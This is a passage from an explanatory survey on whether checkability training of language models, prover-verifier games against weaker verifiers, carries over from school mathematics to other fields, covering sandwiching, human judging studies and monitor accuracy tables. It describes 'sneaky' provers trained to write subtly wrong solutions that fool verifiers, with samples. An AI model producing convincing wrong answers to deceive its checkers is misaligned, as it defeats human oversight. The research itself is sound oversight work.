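# Expert-labelled questions as a test of whether checkability learned on mathematics carries over to other fields

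## What it means for checkability to carry over, and why specialists must label the test

In research on language models, legibility is how well a reader, either a person or a weaker model, can tell from the text of a solution whether it is correct. Legibility matters most when the reader could not have solved the problem alone, because the reader then has little besides the text to judge by. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI published a method for training models to write legible solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, practises writing correct solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, will accept, while the verifier learns to reject wrong solutions that look convincing. The researchers called this checkability training.

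School arithmetic suited the method because every problem comes with an answer key, a stored correct answer that a program can use to score solutions. Hardly anyone needs help checking school arithmetic, but people struggle to check solutions in fields like biochemistry or contract law, where answer keys are scarce and expensive. The method's usefulness therefore depends largely on legibility transfer, which occurs when a model trained to be checkable on mathematics also becomes easier to check in a field where it had no such training. Testing for legibility transfer requires questions that the reader cannot answer but the experimenter can score, and in most advanced fields only specialists can supply them.

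### A solution with a slip in it

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's short account of the work, includes a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. OpenAI also rewarded the prover, in a "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier would believe. One early attempt gets Shawna's age right, 9, but then says that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The later attempt multiplies correctly but finds Shawna's age using the 5 from the sentence about her father instead of the 3, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

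A good reader should accept the solution that ends in 45 and reject the ones that end in 36 and 75. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind OpenAI's account, calls these two requirements completeness and soundness, terms it adapts from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that the reader accepts correct solutions, and soundness means that the reader rejects wrong ones, including those an adversary wrote to deceive.

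Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the right answer to problem $x$ and 0 otherwise, let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score between 0 and 1, and let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution. Soundness requires that $v(x,z') = 0$ whenever $c(x,z') = 0$, for any $z'$ from an adversarial prover of the same model family. For completeness, Kirchner and colleagues require $c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$ on every problem, so the prover must solve every problem correctly and always get the verifier's full score. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that a model can get some problems wrong and still give perfectly checkable solutions to the others, so they require only that $v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$ whenever $c(x,\pi(x)) = 1$. The legibility tax in their title is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable rather than for correctness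 alone.

A transfer test needs Kim and Lee's version of the definition. A model trained on school arithmetic will get many more questions wrong when tested on graduate chemistry, because it lacks the chemistry knowledge. Under the stricter definition, its completeness would fall sharply, and nobody could tell whether its writing had become harder to check.

People and neural networks never fully meet the conditions of completeness and soundness, so experiments measure rates instead. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models as solvers and checkers, uses the true positive rate, which is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. A high true positive rate corresponds to completeness. A low false positive rate corresponds only loosely to soundness,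 because soundness covers every wrong solution that an adversary could devise, while the false positive rate covers only the wrong solutions collected for the test. A verifier that catches a model's ordinary mistakes may still accept a wrong solution devised to fool it.

A judge (the person or model whose verdicts the experimenter scores) needs to be measured on both correct and wrong solutions. If four in five solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate, but its verdicts don't help distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. This judge scores 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

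Not everyone uses the word "legibility" this way. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, find that earlier work uses it inconsistently. Some researchers ask whether a human can follow the text, while others have an AI judge look for meaningless passages. They themselves measure legibility by how often a weak model reaches the right answer after reading part of a strong model's reasoning. For a transfer test, the accuracy of verdicts is the safer measure, because a wrong solution, such as the one that ends in 75, can be very easy to follow.

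### A new reader or a new field

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether checkability carries over from a small model to people. Their prover learned to write solutions that satisfied the small model, and they then showed its solutions to people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. People judged the prover's honest solutions more accurately over the rounds of training, even though the prover had never trained on a human verdict. Both training and test used grade-school word problems, so the experiment did not test transfer to another subject.

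The success with human readers does not establish that checkability transfers to a new field. Kirchner and colleagues write that they did not study such transfer because they trained on only one dataset, but they hope for it in fields where correct answers are too hard or too expensive to collect. They expect that training on a diverse set of fields could help, which is a weaker claim than that training on mathematics alone would be enough. OpenAI also acknowledges that the work used a single dataset and still needed correct answers for training.

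Two years later, carry-over beyond mathematics is still mostly a hope. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a verifier to read proofs in ordinary language, using correctness labels derived from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. It also leaves other fields to future work. No published study appears to have trained checkability on mathematics and then tested it on expert-labelled questions from another field, so all the evidence is indirect.

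Some of that evidence is easy to over-read. Training on mathematics can raise a model's accuracy elsewhere. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), models trained on integration problems rose from 34.65% to 39.63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote and validated. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 3.2 to 6.8 points, so it is probably not noise. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports a similar effect within mathematics. A model trained only on grade-school problems, and only on solutions whose reasoning had passed checks, rose from 45.5% to 51.2% on the harder MATH-500.

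In both results, the researchers counted right answers but did not measure legibility, meaning whether a reader could tell right solutions from wrong ones. Legibility can fall even as accuracy rises. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover for correctness alone, it solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to judge. Higher accuracy can also make a careless judge look better, because a judge who accepts every solution is right more often as the model improves.

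### Hidden from the judge, known to the experimenter

The questions in a transfer test must be too hard for the judge to answer without the solution, but the experimenter must still know the answers.

The condition on the judge is needed because any adult can work out that Shawna's father is 45, compare that with the last line of the solution, and give a correct verdict without reading the rest, so the verdict measures the adult's arithmetic. The 45-second limit makes this shortcut harder, but it is an artificial handicap, and with a few more minutes most of the judges would not have needed the solution. A physics graduate reading a solution in organic chemistry lacks knowledge that more time alone will not supply.

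An experimenter who does not know the answer either cannot score the judges' verdicts. Asking judges how clear or convincing they found the text is no substitute, because a sneaky prover's text is meant to seem clear and convincing.

The solution is to have people who know more than the judge score the test, and to keep them out of everything else. This design is older than checkability training. Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), called it "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for techniques that let the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. A leading example was medical advice, where people with no medical training try to get good advice from a model and doctors then judge whether they succeeded. In the discussion under the essay, Cotra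 endorsed a strict version in which the experts and all data from them stay out of the training.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned this into an experimental procedure and tried it on a small scale in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Ten participants answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chat model. Five answered specialised exam questions, and five answered questions about long stories they had too little time to read. The researchers excluded one participant from each group's results. The one excluded from the exam group scored 84% without help, against 57% for the other four, and also beat the model. Someone like that may not need the model's help, so including them would have mixed their own knowledge with the effect of the technique. A transfer test has the same problem with any judge who turns out to know the field.

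Bowman and colleagues also did without live experts. Their questions already had answer keys, so the stored labels could replace an expert's evaluation at the end. They count this as a relaxation of the full design, with the drawback that the experimenter cannot measure how well a model would have done under careful expert supervision. For legibility transfer this drawback seems acceptable, since the experimenter only needs to measure how often the judge's verdict agrees with the truth. Newer work, such as *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), still follows the rule that the expert evaluator takes no part in producing the output.

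Researchers train a prover to be checkable on mathematics and then stop training. The prover then writes solutions to questions from a held-out domain, a field that the researchers left out of checkability training and use only for testing. A judge reads each solution and says whether it is correct. The researchers then compare the judge's verdicts with the expert labels, which are specialists' verdicts on what is correct and which the judge has not seen. They do the same with solutions from a model that had no checkability training, because a claim of transfer is a claim that this training made a difference. If the verifier's training had included expert labels, a good score would show only that training on science helps with science.

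Which field to hold out depends on who can establish the correct answers. Harder mathematics is the easiest choice, because competition problems come with answer keys and many judges cannot solve them. But a good result there would show only that checkability extends to harder problems, and would leave the change of subject untested. Graduate science changes the subject, and its questions usually still have one right answer, provided that one trained specialist writes each question and another confirms it. Sets like GPQA Diamond are therefore the natural candidates.

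Legal analysis is less clear-cut. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a court would enforce a particular clause without either having made a mistake, and appeal courts publish dissents. If the judge in the experiment sides with the lawyer who did not write the label, the scoring program records an error that may not be one. This is unfortunate because people already expect written justification in law, and Kirchner and colleagues use court opinions to explain what they mean by legibility. The law-school admission puzzles that Roytburg and colleagues include among their tests do not test legal analysis. They have single correct answers because they are exercises in formal logic, and solving them requires no knowledge of law.

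### Reasons to expect transfer, and to doubt it

Checkability learned on mathematics might carry over to other fields because the changes it makes to the writing are not specific to arithmetic. Before checkability training, OpenAI's sample solution to the Shawna problem is two sentences long. After five rounds, it gives each age and its source in the problem, and shows one multiplication at a time. A physics derivation is also easier to check if the writer states what is given and takes one step per line. Legibility also seems to depend partly on the writer. When Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 models by how much their reasoning helped weaker models, the rankings were similar for mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate science. However, the study used existing models and did not train any of them for checkability.

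The argument against carry-over is that checking a solution in another field can require facts the reader doesn't know. Suppose a question asks how many pieces a ring of DNA falls into when the enzyme EcoRI cuts it. A careful writer would state that EcoRI cuts at the sequence GAATTC, point to the three places where that sequence occurs, and conclude that there are three pieces. A patient reader can confirm the count. But if the writer gives the sequence as GGATCC, which is the site for a different enzyme, the reader can't catch the error by going back to the question, because the question never mentions the site. The slip has the same form as the 5 in place of the 3, but the fix that worked for Shawna doesn't work here. A reader who doesn't already know the site has to take it on trust, however many steps the writer spells out. Roytburg and colleagues reach much the same conclusion for graduate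 science, where their measure stopped predicting how well weak models could check solutions once they controlled for length.

Experiments on checking in general give broadly similar results. Lu and colleagues find that verification helps most on mathematical and logical tasks. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a prover and a verifier from different companies worked through 513 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The answers the pair marked as high-confidence were right 77% of the time in mathematics and 50% of the time in biology and medicine. The pair knew more mathematics, which explains some of that difference, so it is better to compare the accuracy of the high-confidence answers with that of the rest. The gap was 49 percentage points in mathematics, 17 in biology and medicine, and 15 in physics. Chemistry was an exception, with a gap of 48 points, but it had only 26 questions,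 and the pair marked about nine of those answers as high-confidence.

School word problems also give a prover no practice at supporting claims that come from outside the question, or at warning the reader that a claim comes from memory, as science demands. The Shawna problem, for example, contains every fact the prover needs. On scientific questions, the prover might keep the short steps and orderly layout of a checkable solution, though these guarantee much less there. Judges would then accept more correct solutions, raising completeness, but also more wrong ones, lowering soundness. An experimenter who counted only the correct solutions that judges accepted would report a success.

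## Experiments that trained models to be checkable on mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues trained their models on a public collection of grade-school word problems plus 100,000 more that ChatGPT generated. They randomly assigned half the problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two models never trained on the same question. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the verifier's initial, general training (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

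### The game on paper

Kirchner and colleagues describe the training as a game. A single prover plays two roles: given problem $x$, it writes $h(x)$ when its instructions tell it to be helpful and $s(x)$ when they tell it to be sneaky. As before, $c(x,z)$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $v(x,z)$ is the verifier's score. The verifier's utility is

$$R_V=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x))\big),$$

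where the loss $\ell$ is zero only if the score equals the truth. In words, the verifier pays for every gap between its score and the truth, and helpful and sneaky solutions count equally. The prover's utility is

$$R_P=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,r\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,r\big(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x))\big).$$

The second input to $r$ is 1 when the solution suits the prover's role, meaning a correct solution from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover. The reward $r$ must be higher for any solution that suits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, it must increase with the verifier's score.

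The verifier moves first, and the prover then plays its best reply. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy, given that order of play. Kirchner and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that a verifier and a helpful prover form part of such an equilibrium exactly when the pair is complete and sound. The proof is by contradiction. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution, since its reward rises with the score, and the verifier would incur an avoidable loss. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, the first condition on $r$ implies that it could earn more by switching to a correct solution.

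The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, that every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution, and that a verifier with zero loss is available. Kirchner and colleagues concede that language models cover only some of the possible mappings and that nothing guarantees training will find the equilibrium. More importantly for transfer, the theorem covers only problems in the training distribution, so it would still hold if a verifier trained on arithmetic made no errors there but was useless on every chemistry problem.

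### A round of training

Each round starts with the verifier. In practice its score, now written $V$, can be any real number, and it learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. With $z^+$ for a correct solution and $z^-$ for a wrong one, it minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,V(x,z)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the verifier scores the solution ending in 45 one point above the solution ending in 75, the first term is about 0.31. If it ranks them the other way round by one point, the term is about 1.31. The $\lambda$ term keeps the scores centred near zero, because otherwise the verifier could add any constant to all its scores on a problem at no cost.

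Half of the verifier's training solutions are correct and half are wrong. In the first round they all come from the starting model, and in later rounds the researchers mix in solutions from the provers of every earlier round. They reset the prover and the verifier to their starting weights each round, so only the solutions accumulate, including the tricks that worked before.

Then the prover trains by reinforcement learning, with its role drawn at random for each problem. The instructions for the sneaky role ask for a subtle flaw "as an additional study aid" and warn against pointing it out. The reward that worked best is the signed relative convincingness reward. The researchers sample a batch of solutions to one problem and subtract the batch's average verifier score from each score, giving $V'$. The reward for a solution is then

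$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role,}\\-V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not,}\\-1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover might write four solutions with $V'$ of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −2. The first earns 2 if it is correct, and the second earns −0.5 if it is wrong. The other two earn −1 even if they are correct. A wrong solution that is slightly more convincing than average therefore earns more than a correct one that is slightly less convincing than average, which violates the first condition in the theory. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way deliberately, to put convincingness ahead of correctness during learning.

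They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gives the verifier's score when the solution suits the role and a fixed −2 when it doesn't, but it worked worse. They attribute this to the helpful and sneaky roles soon settling into different writing styles, which let the verifier predict correctness from style without learning to check anything. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. Under the reward that worked, its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. Under the alternative reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart. This is a concern for transfer, because a verifier that has only learned to recognise the style of sneaky arithmetic has learned nothing useful about chemistry, and neither has a prover trained to score well with it.

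A round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. This took more steps in later rounds, which suggests the verifier was getting harder to fool. But the two roles share one set of weights, so interference between them might have caused the delay. The researchers therefore also trained separate, purely sneaky provers against each verifier, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of the three kinds fooled verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, at least for 8,000 training steps. Two of the three still fooled verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

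### Seventy-five people with 45 seconds each

The human study used problems from the test set. The solutions came from the starting model, the helpful prover at the end of each round, and a comparison prover trained only for correctness, taken after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues used at most one correct and one wrong solution per problem from each prover. In each round, they left out around a third of the problems because the 128 samples were either all correct or all wrong.

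The researchers recruited 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each worked for at most four hours, was paid for finishing and never learned whether their verdicts were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who, by a statistical test, did no better than chance. The study collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balance of correct and wrong solutions from each prover, so plain accuracy here is close to balanced accuracy.

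The contractors could reliably judge the starting model's solutions. Training the model for correctness alone made the contractors slower and less accurate, with nearly twice as many errors according to OpenAI. The comparison prover had begun to solve each problem in several ways within one solution. Later its text became largely unintelligible, though it still ended in the right number. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to be able to check the solution.

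Under checkability training, the contractors' accuracy rose from round to round and they needed less time. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, although the prover now solved far more problems. The training therefore preserved the starting model's legibility but showed no clear gain over it, even on arithmetic. The gain appears only in comparison with a prover trained for correctness alone. If a transfer test in chemistry used only the starting model for comparison, researchers could find no difference and wrongly conclude that nothing had carried over.

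The wrong solutions in the main study were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. Sneaky solutions appeared only in an earlier pilot with 10 contractors and a one-minute limit. These contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue distorted the results. The pilot is still their only evidence that people got worse at catching sneaky solutions as training went on. Their finding that people judged no better when the prover was trained only to maximise the verifier's score also comes from the pilot. The main study therefore supports a claim about ordinary errors, and how well people catch solutions written to fool them remains poorly measured, even for school arithmetic.

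### How weak the verifier should be

Training went much the same way when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and the prover's writing incoherent. Given the problem about Shawna's father, one prover trained this way wrote about dollars instead of ages, worked out 3 × 5 as 190 and answered 385. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust, and the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to judge. The human evidence that these solutions were hard to judge comes from the flawed pilot.

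Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They don't rule out the more mundane explanation that they had tuned the mixture of training solutions for only one verifier size.

If the suggested explanation is right, the workable range probably depends on the field. A small model that can follow 3 × 3 = 9 may be unable to follow a reaction mechanism, so the same pair of models could fall within the range for arithmetic and well outside it for organic chemistry. Nobody seems to have measured this. It matters for a transfer test because the prover learns on mathematics to satisfy a reader with certain abilities, and the reader of its chemistry answers will have different ones.

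### The legibility tax and the translator

According to OpenAI, training for checkability improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee read the accuracies as roughly 60% with checkability training and 80% with correctness-only training, a gap known as the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated this tax because their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. That is harder than solving a problem on scrap paper and then writing out a clean copy, as a person can. They also say they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

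Kim and Lee built the clean-copy version in 2026, calling it a decoupled prover-verifier game. They train a solver for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's rough working $w$ and rewrites it as $\tau(w)$. In its faithful role the translator must keep the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right. In its sneaky role it receives the true answer $y$ as well, and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier's utility is the same as before, with the translator's texts in place of the prover's. The translator's is

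$$R_T=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r\big(v(x,\tau(w)),\,f(w,\tau(w))\big)+r\big(v(x,\tau'(w,y)),\,1-c(x,\tau'(w,y))\big)\Big],$$

where $\tau'$ is the sneaky translation and $f$ is 1 if the translation ends in the solver's answer and 0 otherwise.

Their theorem follows the pattern of the original. The players are at an equilibrium with the verifier moving first exactly when the translator is faithful and the translator and verifier together are complete and sound. The theorem no longer requires correctness, because a translator can't correct a solver that is wrong. At equilibrium, the faithful translator passes on the solver's mistake unchanged, and the verifier rejects it.

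In training, Kim and Lee add a rule to the reward that isn't in the theorem. When the solver's answer is wrong, they reverse the sign of the faithful translator's reward for an above-average score, so the translator no longer gains by making a mistake look good. The change is sensible, but it uses the answer key, so this version of the method also depends on labelled problems for training.

Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI did. The solver and translator used a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier used a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for each side, and tested on 1,024. The untrained model got 9.6% right and the trained solver got 57.0%. Adding the translator gave 56.9%, so the tax was only 0.1 percentage points. Their reproduction of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%.

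That last figure probably exaggerates the advantage. The reproduction differed from the original in its models, its learning algorithm and the verifier's loss, and its sneaky prover received the correct answer. Kim and Lee also point out that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be a main cause of the low accuracy. As for the 56.9%, the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require the translator to end with it. The translator did so on 99.8% of test problems, which is about the rate that should be expected from any model able to copy a number.

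Kim and Lee ran no human study to test whether the translations are easier to check, which is the important question. Their evidence is that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, along with some sample texts that they describe as shorter and better structured. In one worrying sample, the problem is to find how many books a librarian lent in total, given 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before the game began, the faithful translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, it gave the 42 and the 126 and then stated the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's text from the same round goes through the same two steps and answers 126. The faithful text is shorter, but it omits the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. One sample proves little,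 but human judges would probably expose this kind of fault.

Decoupling is still attractive for a transfer test. An experimenter could train a translator on arithmetic and then give it the working of a solver that can answer chemistry questions. The solver's accuracy would be fixed in advance, so any change in the judges' accuracy would come from the rewriting. Nobody appears to have tried this. The obvious risk is that the solver leaves out the fact its answer depends on, and a translator trained only on school mathematics fills the gap with something plausible.

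### Related training on other material

Few researchers seem to have repeated the full game with language models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar method, the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues (2025), in which the trained model must convince a fixed verifier specified by hand. This method doesn't require training a verifier, but it only works in fields where someone can write down the complete checking procedure. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) generalise the game so that the agents learn to question and answer each other. Their example is code, where the agents must decide whether a program meets its specification. This is a modest change of subject from mathematics, since the checker can read what the program has to do in the specification, much as it can read the numbers in a word problem.

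Other groups also reward text that another model can use, but without the sneaky prover. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) probably come closest to the missing experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 competition-style problems from the MATH collection. They cut each solution off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gave the beginning to a smaller model to finish. The trained model earned a reward of 1 if the smaller model reached the correct answer, and only 0.1 for reaching it itself. This reward is close to what Roytburg and colleagues measure in existing models.

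Lee and colleagues then tested the model on GPQA, the collection of graduate science questions that contains GPQA Diamond. Accuracy was 32.4% before training, 33.0% after ordinary training for correctness and 34.8% after training with the new reward. They conclude that the reward is "largely domain-agnostic". But the science results show only how often the model itself was right, either in a single attempt or by majority vote over several. They tested whether the smaller model could use its solutions only on mathematics. Giving the smaller model the truncated science solutions too would have provided some direct evidence of transfer, but no evidence about whether a reader can spot a wrong solution.

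Even on mathematics, a model's success at finishing a solution it didn't start is hard to interpret. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) tested this on AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students. When the receiving model had to answer immediately from a partial solution, it was usually right only if the text already contained the final answer. When it could keep reasoning, it often succeeded with less of the solution by continuing the work itself. Lee and colleagues let their smaller model continue, so their reward depends on both the clarity of the text and the smaller model's own skill.

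Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, went furthest beyond mathematics, training small models on 40 kinds of computer-generated puzzle, including algorithmic and logical tasks. They deleted the final answer from each solution and asked a stronger model what the answer was, once with the question and once without it. If the two replies agreed, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. They acknowledge that the test is lenient. Unlike a test of legibility, it passes a wrong solution that points clearly to a wrong answer.

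Training for correctness alone lowered sufficiency on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations, and sufficiency rose. On a task about rearranging matrices, it got more answers right, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. The same training method had opposite effects on the two tasks, which is a reason to be careful about using results on arithmetic to predict results in a new field. Adding sufficiency to the reward raised it without lowering accuracy, so there was no legibility tax here. But the requirement was also weaker, because the reader was a strong model and nobody was trying to fool it.

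Yu and colleagues also found an easier remedy. For eight tasks with almost no sufficiency, most of them non-mathematical, they trained the model before reinforcement learning on solutions that a stronger model had written as if teaching a student. Sufficiency ended below 0.1 without these examples, but reached about 0.65 with 64 of them and about 0.75 with 512. If something similar held in graduate science, a few dozen well-written solutions from specialists might improve legibility there more than checkability training on arithmetic would. A transfer test would need to exclude such solutions, but someone who only wants readable chemistry could use them.

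In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) study whether a model's written reasoning faithfully and informatively reflects its computation, a property related to legibility but distinct from it. They found that this property sometimes improves early in training for correctness, even when training does not target it. The improvement depended strongly on the training data, whose diversity was critical, and better problem-solving did not imply it. This fits the guess by Kirchner and colleagues that training on diverse fields would help legibility generalise.

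### What school arithmetic leaves out

For grade-school problems, there is good evidence that training only for correctness can make solutions harder to judge, and that a game against a much weaker verifier can prevent much of the damage. Both findings rest on a single human study at one company. The most encouraging result is that checkability carried over from a small model to people, but this is also the result for which the peculiarities of the training data matter most.

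Solutions to school problems are short enough for a contractor to read in full in 45 seconds and for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call the dataset relatively easy and its solutions "quite standardized". Their starting model had also trained on human-written derivations, so it already had the legible style that the game preserved. When they repeated the training without first using those derivations, the learning curves looked similar, but they report no human judgements of the resulting text. A model may not have an equally legible style to preserve when it writes about immunology.

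Each school arithmetic problem also has one numerical answer, which bad reasoning will rarely reach by accident. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will get another 15% right by luck, so more than a quarter of its "correct" solutions will have no sound reasoning behind them. A judge who rightly distrusts one of those solutions is marked wrong. This rarely happens to the verifier in school arithmetic, so training on it gives little indication of how well the method handles such cases.

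The most serious limit of these experiments is that a reader can recompute almost every step in mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues stress that their prover is more capable than their verifier but has no private information, unlike the models in earlier debate experiments, where one side had read a story that the judge had not. Graduate science involves some gap in both ability and information, because a judge may not know facts like the EcoRI cutting site. *Trust but Verify* makes a similar distinction for existing models between faulty inferences, which a verifier can catch without expertise in the field, and confident false beliefs, which are harder to catch.

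A few school problems do depend on outside facts. In one, Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 to February 28, and the solver has to know how long the months are. A sneaky solution from round 3 put November at 11 days, and the verifier still gave it a high score. Any adult would reject that solution, because the length of November is common knowledge.

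## Studies that compare checking across mathematics, logic and graduate science

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of legibility transfer, though Kirchner and colleagues wanted to extend their training to harder mathematics, coding and data on human preferences. The evidence is indirect. Some studies compare how well weak models check existing solutions in different fields. One experiment trained an unrelated habit on mathematics and looked for it elsewhere. In other studies, people or weak models judged claims they could not settle from their own knowledge.

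### Finishing what a stronger model began

Roytburg and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of fields. They gave 7,033 questions to 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and collected the 84,396 resulting traces. The questions were 5,000 competition problems from the MATH collection, 448 graduate science questions from GPQA and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They left out the leading commercial models because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning.

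The main measure, transfer utility, shows how much the beginning of a trace helps a weaker model. The researchers cut a correct trace after every third sentence, gave the problem and the opening to a small model, and let it finish. They used two small models, with 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters.

Suppose a solution to the Shawna problem has four sentences: Aliya is 3; Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9; her father is five times as old as she is; he is 45. If a weak model fails after reading one sentence but succeeds after two, three or four, the solution has a transfer utility of 3/4. If another solution talks vaguely about ratios and gives the number 45 only at the end, the weak model might succeed only after the last sentence, for a utility of 1/4. In the real experiment, $\mu(x)$ is the weak models' average accuracy after reading the first $x$ per cent of a trace, $X$ is the set of points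 2, 4, …, 100, and the utility is

$$U=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu(x).$$

A trace that gave the answer in its first sentence would score very well on this measure without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second measure, of how evenly the help is spread. If $h(x)$ is the share of traces on which the weak model first succeeds at point $x$, this measure is

$$E=-\frac{1}{\log|X|}\sum_{x\in X}h(x)\log h(x),$$

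which is 0 when the weak model always first succeeds at the same point and 1 when the first successes are spread evenly over all 50 points.

More accurate models tended to have lower utility. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 on utility, while OpenReasoning-32B ranked second on utility with an accuracy of 58%. The rank correlation between accuracy and utility was −0.39, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The reported 95% interval is narrow, at −0.42 to −0.36, but it comes from resampling traces and leaves out the uncertainty from having only 12 models. The length limit may also have affected the result. Models could write at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 on GPQA, where it got 29% right, so some of its failures may be answers cut off by the limit.

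Transfer utility differs from the legibility that a transfer test has to measure, because the weak model never judges whether a trace is correct and the main measure uses only correct traces. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment on checking.

### Judging the whole solution

Three small models served as monitors. Each read a question and a complete trace, then had to answer yes if the reasoning was fully correct and no if it contained any mistake. The published results cover 11 of the 12 reasoning models.

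For natural errors, the researchers used wrong traces on problems that most of the reasoning models had failed. These mistakes are realistic, but they come from unusually hard problems. For inserted errors, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put one mistake in the middle of a correct trace and carry it through to a wrong answer. They rejected edits that revealed the mistake with words like "incorrect" or changed the trace's length by more than 15%.

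The instructions to Gemini included an example about the kinetic energy of an electron at half the speed of light. The correct working uses √(1 − 0.5²). The altered working omits the square and uses √(1 − 0.5), and the remaining steps follow correctly from that error, giving an energy of 3.39 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules instead of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁴. Anyone who knows the formula can catch the error, but the question doesn't supply the formula.

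The monitors' balanced accuracy differed greatly between fields. Guessing would give 50%.

| Monitor | Errors | MATH | LSAT | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) | inserted | 86.5% | 64.6% | 56.9% |
| | natural | 79.3% | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | inserted | 85.2% | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| | natural | 70.4% | 81.4% | 51.2% |
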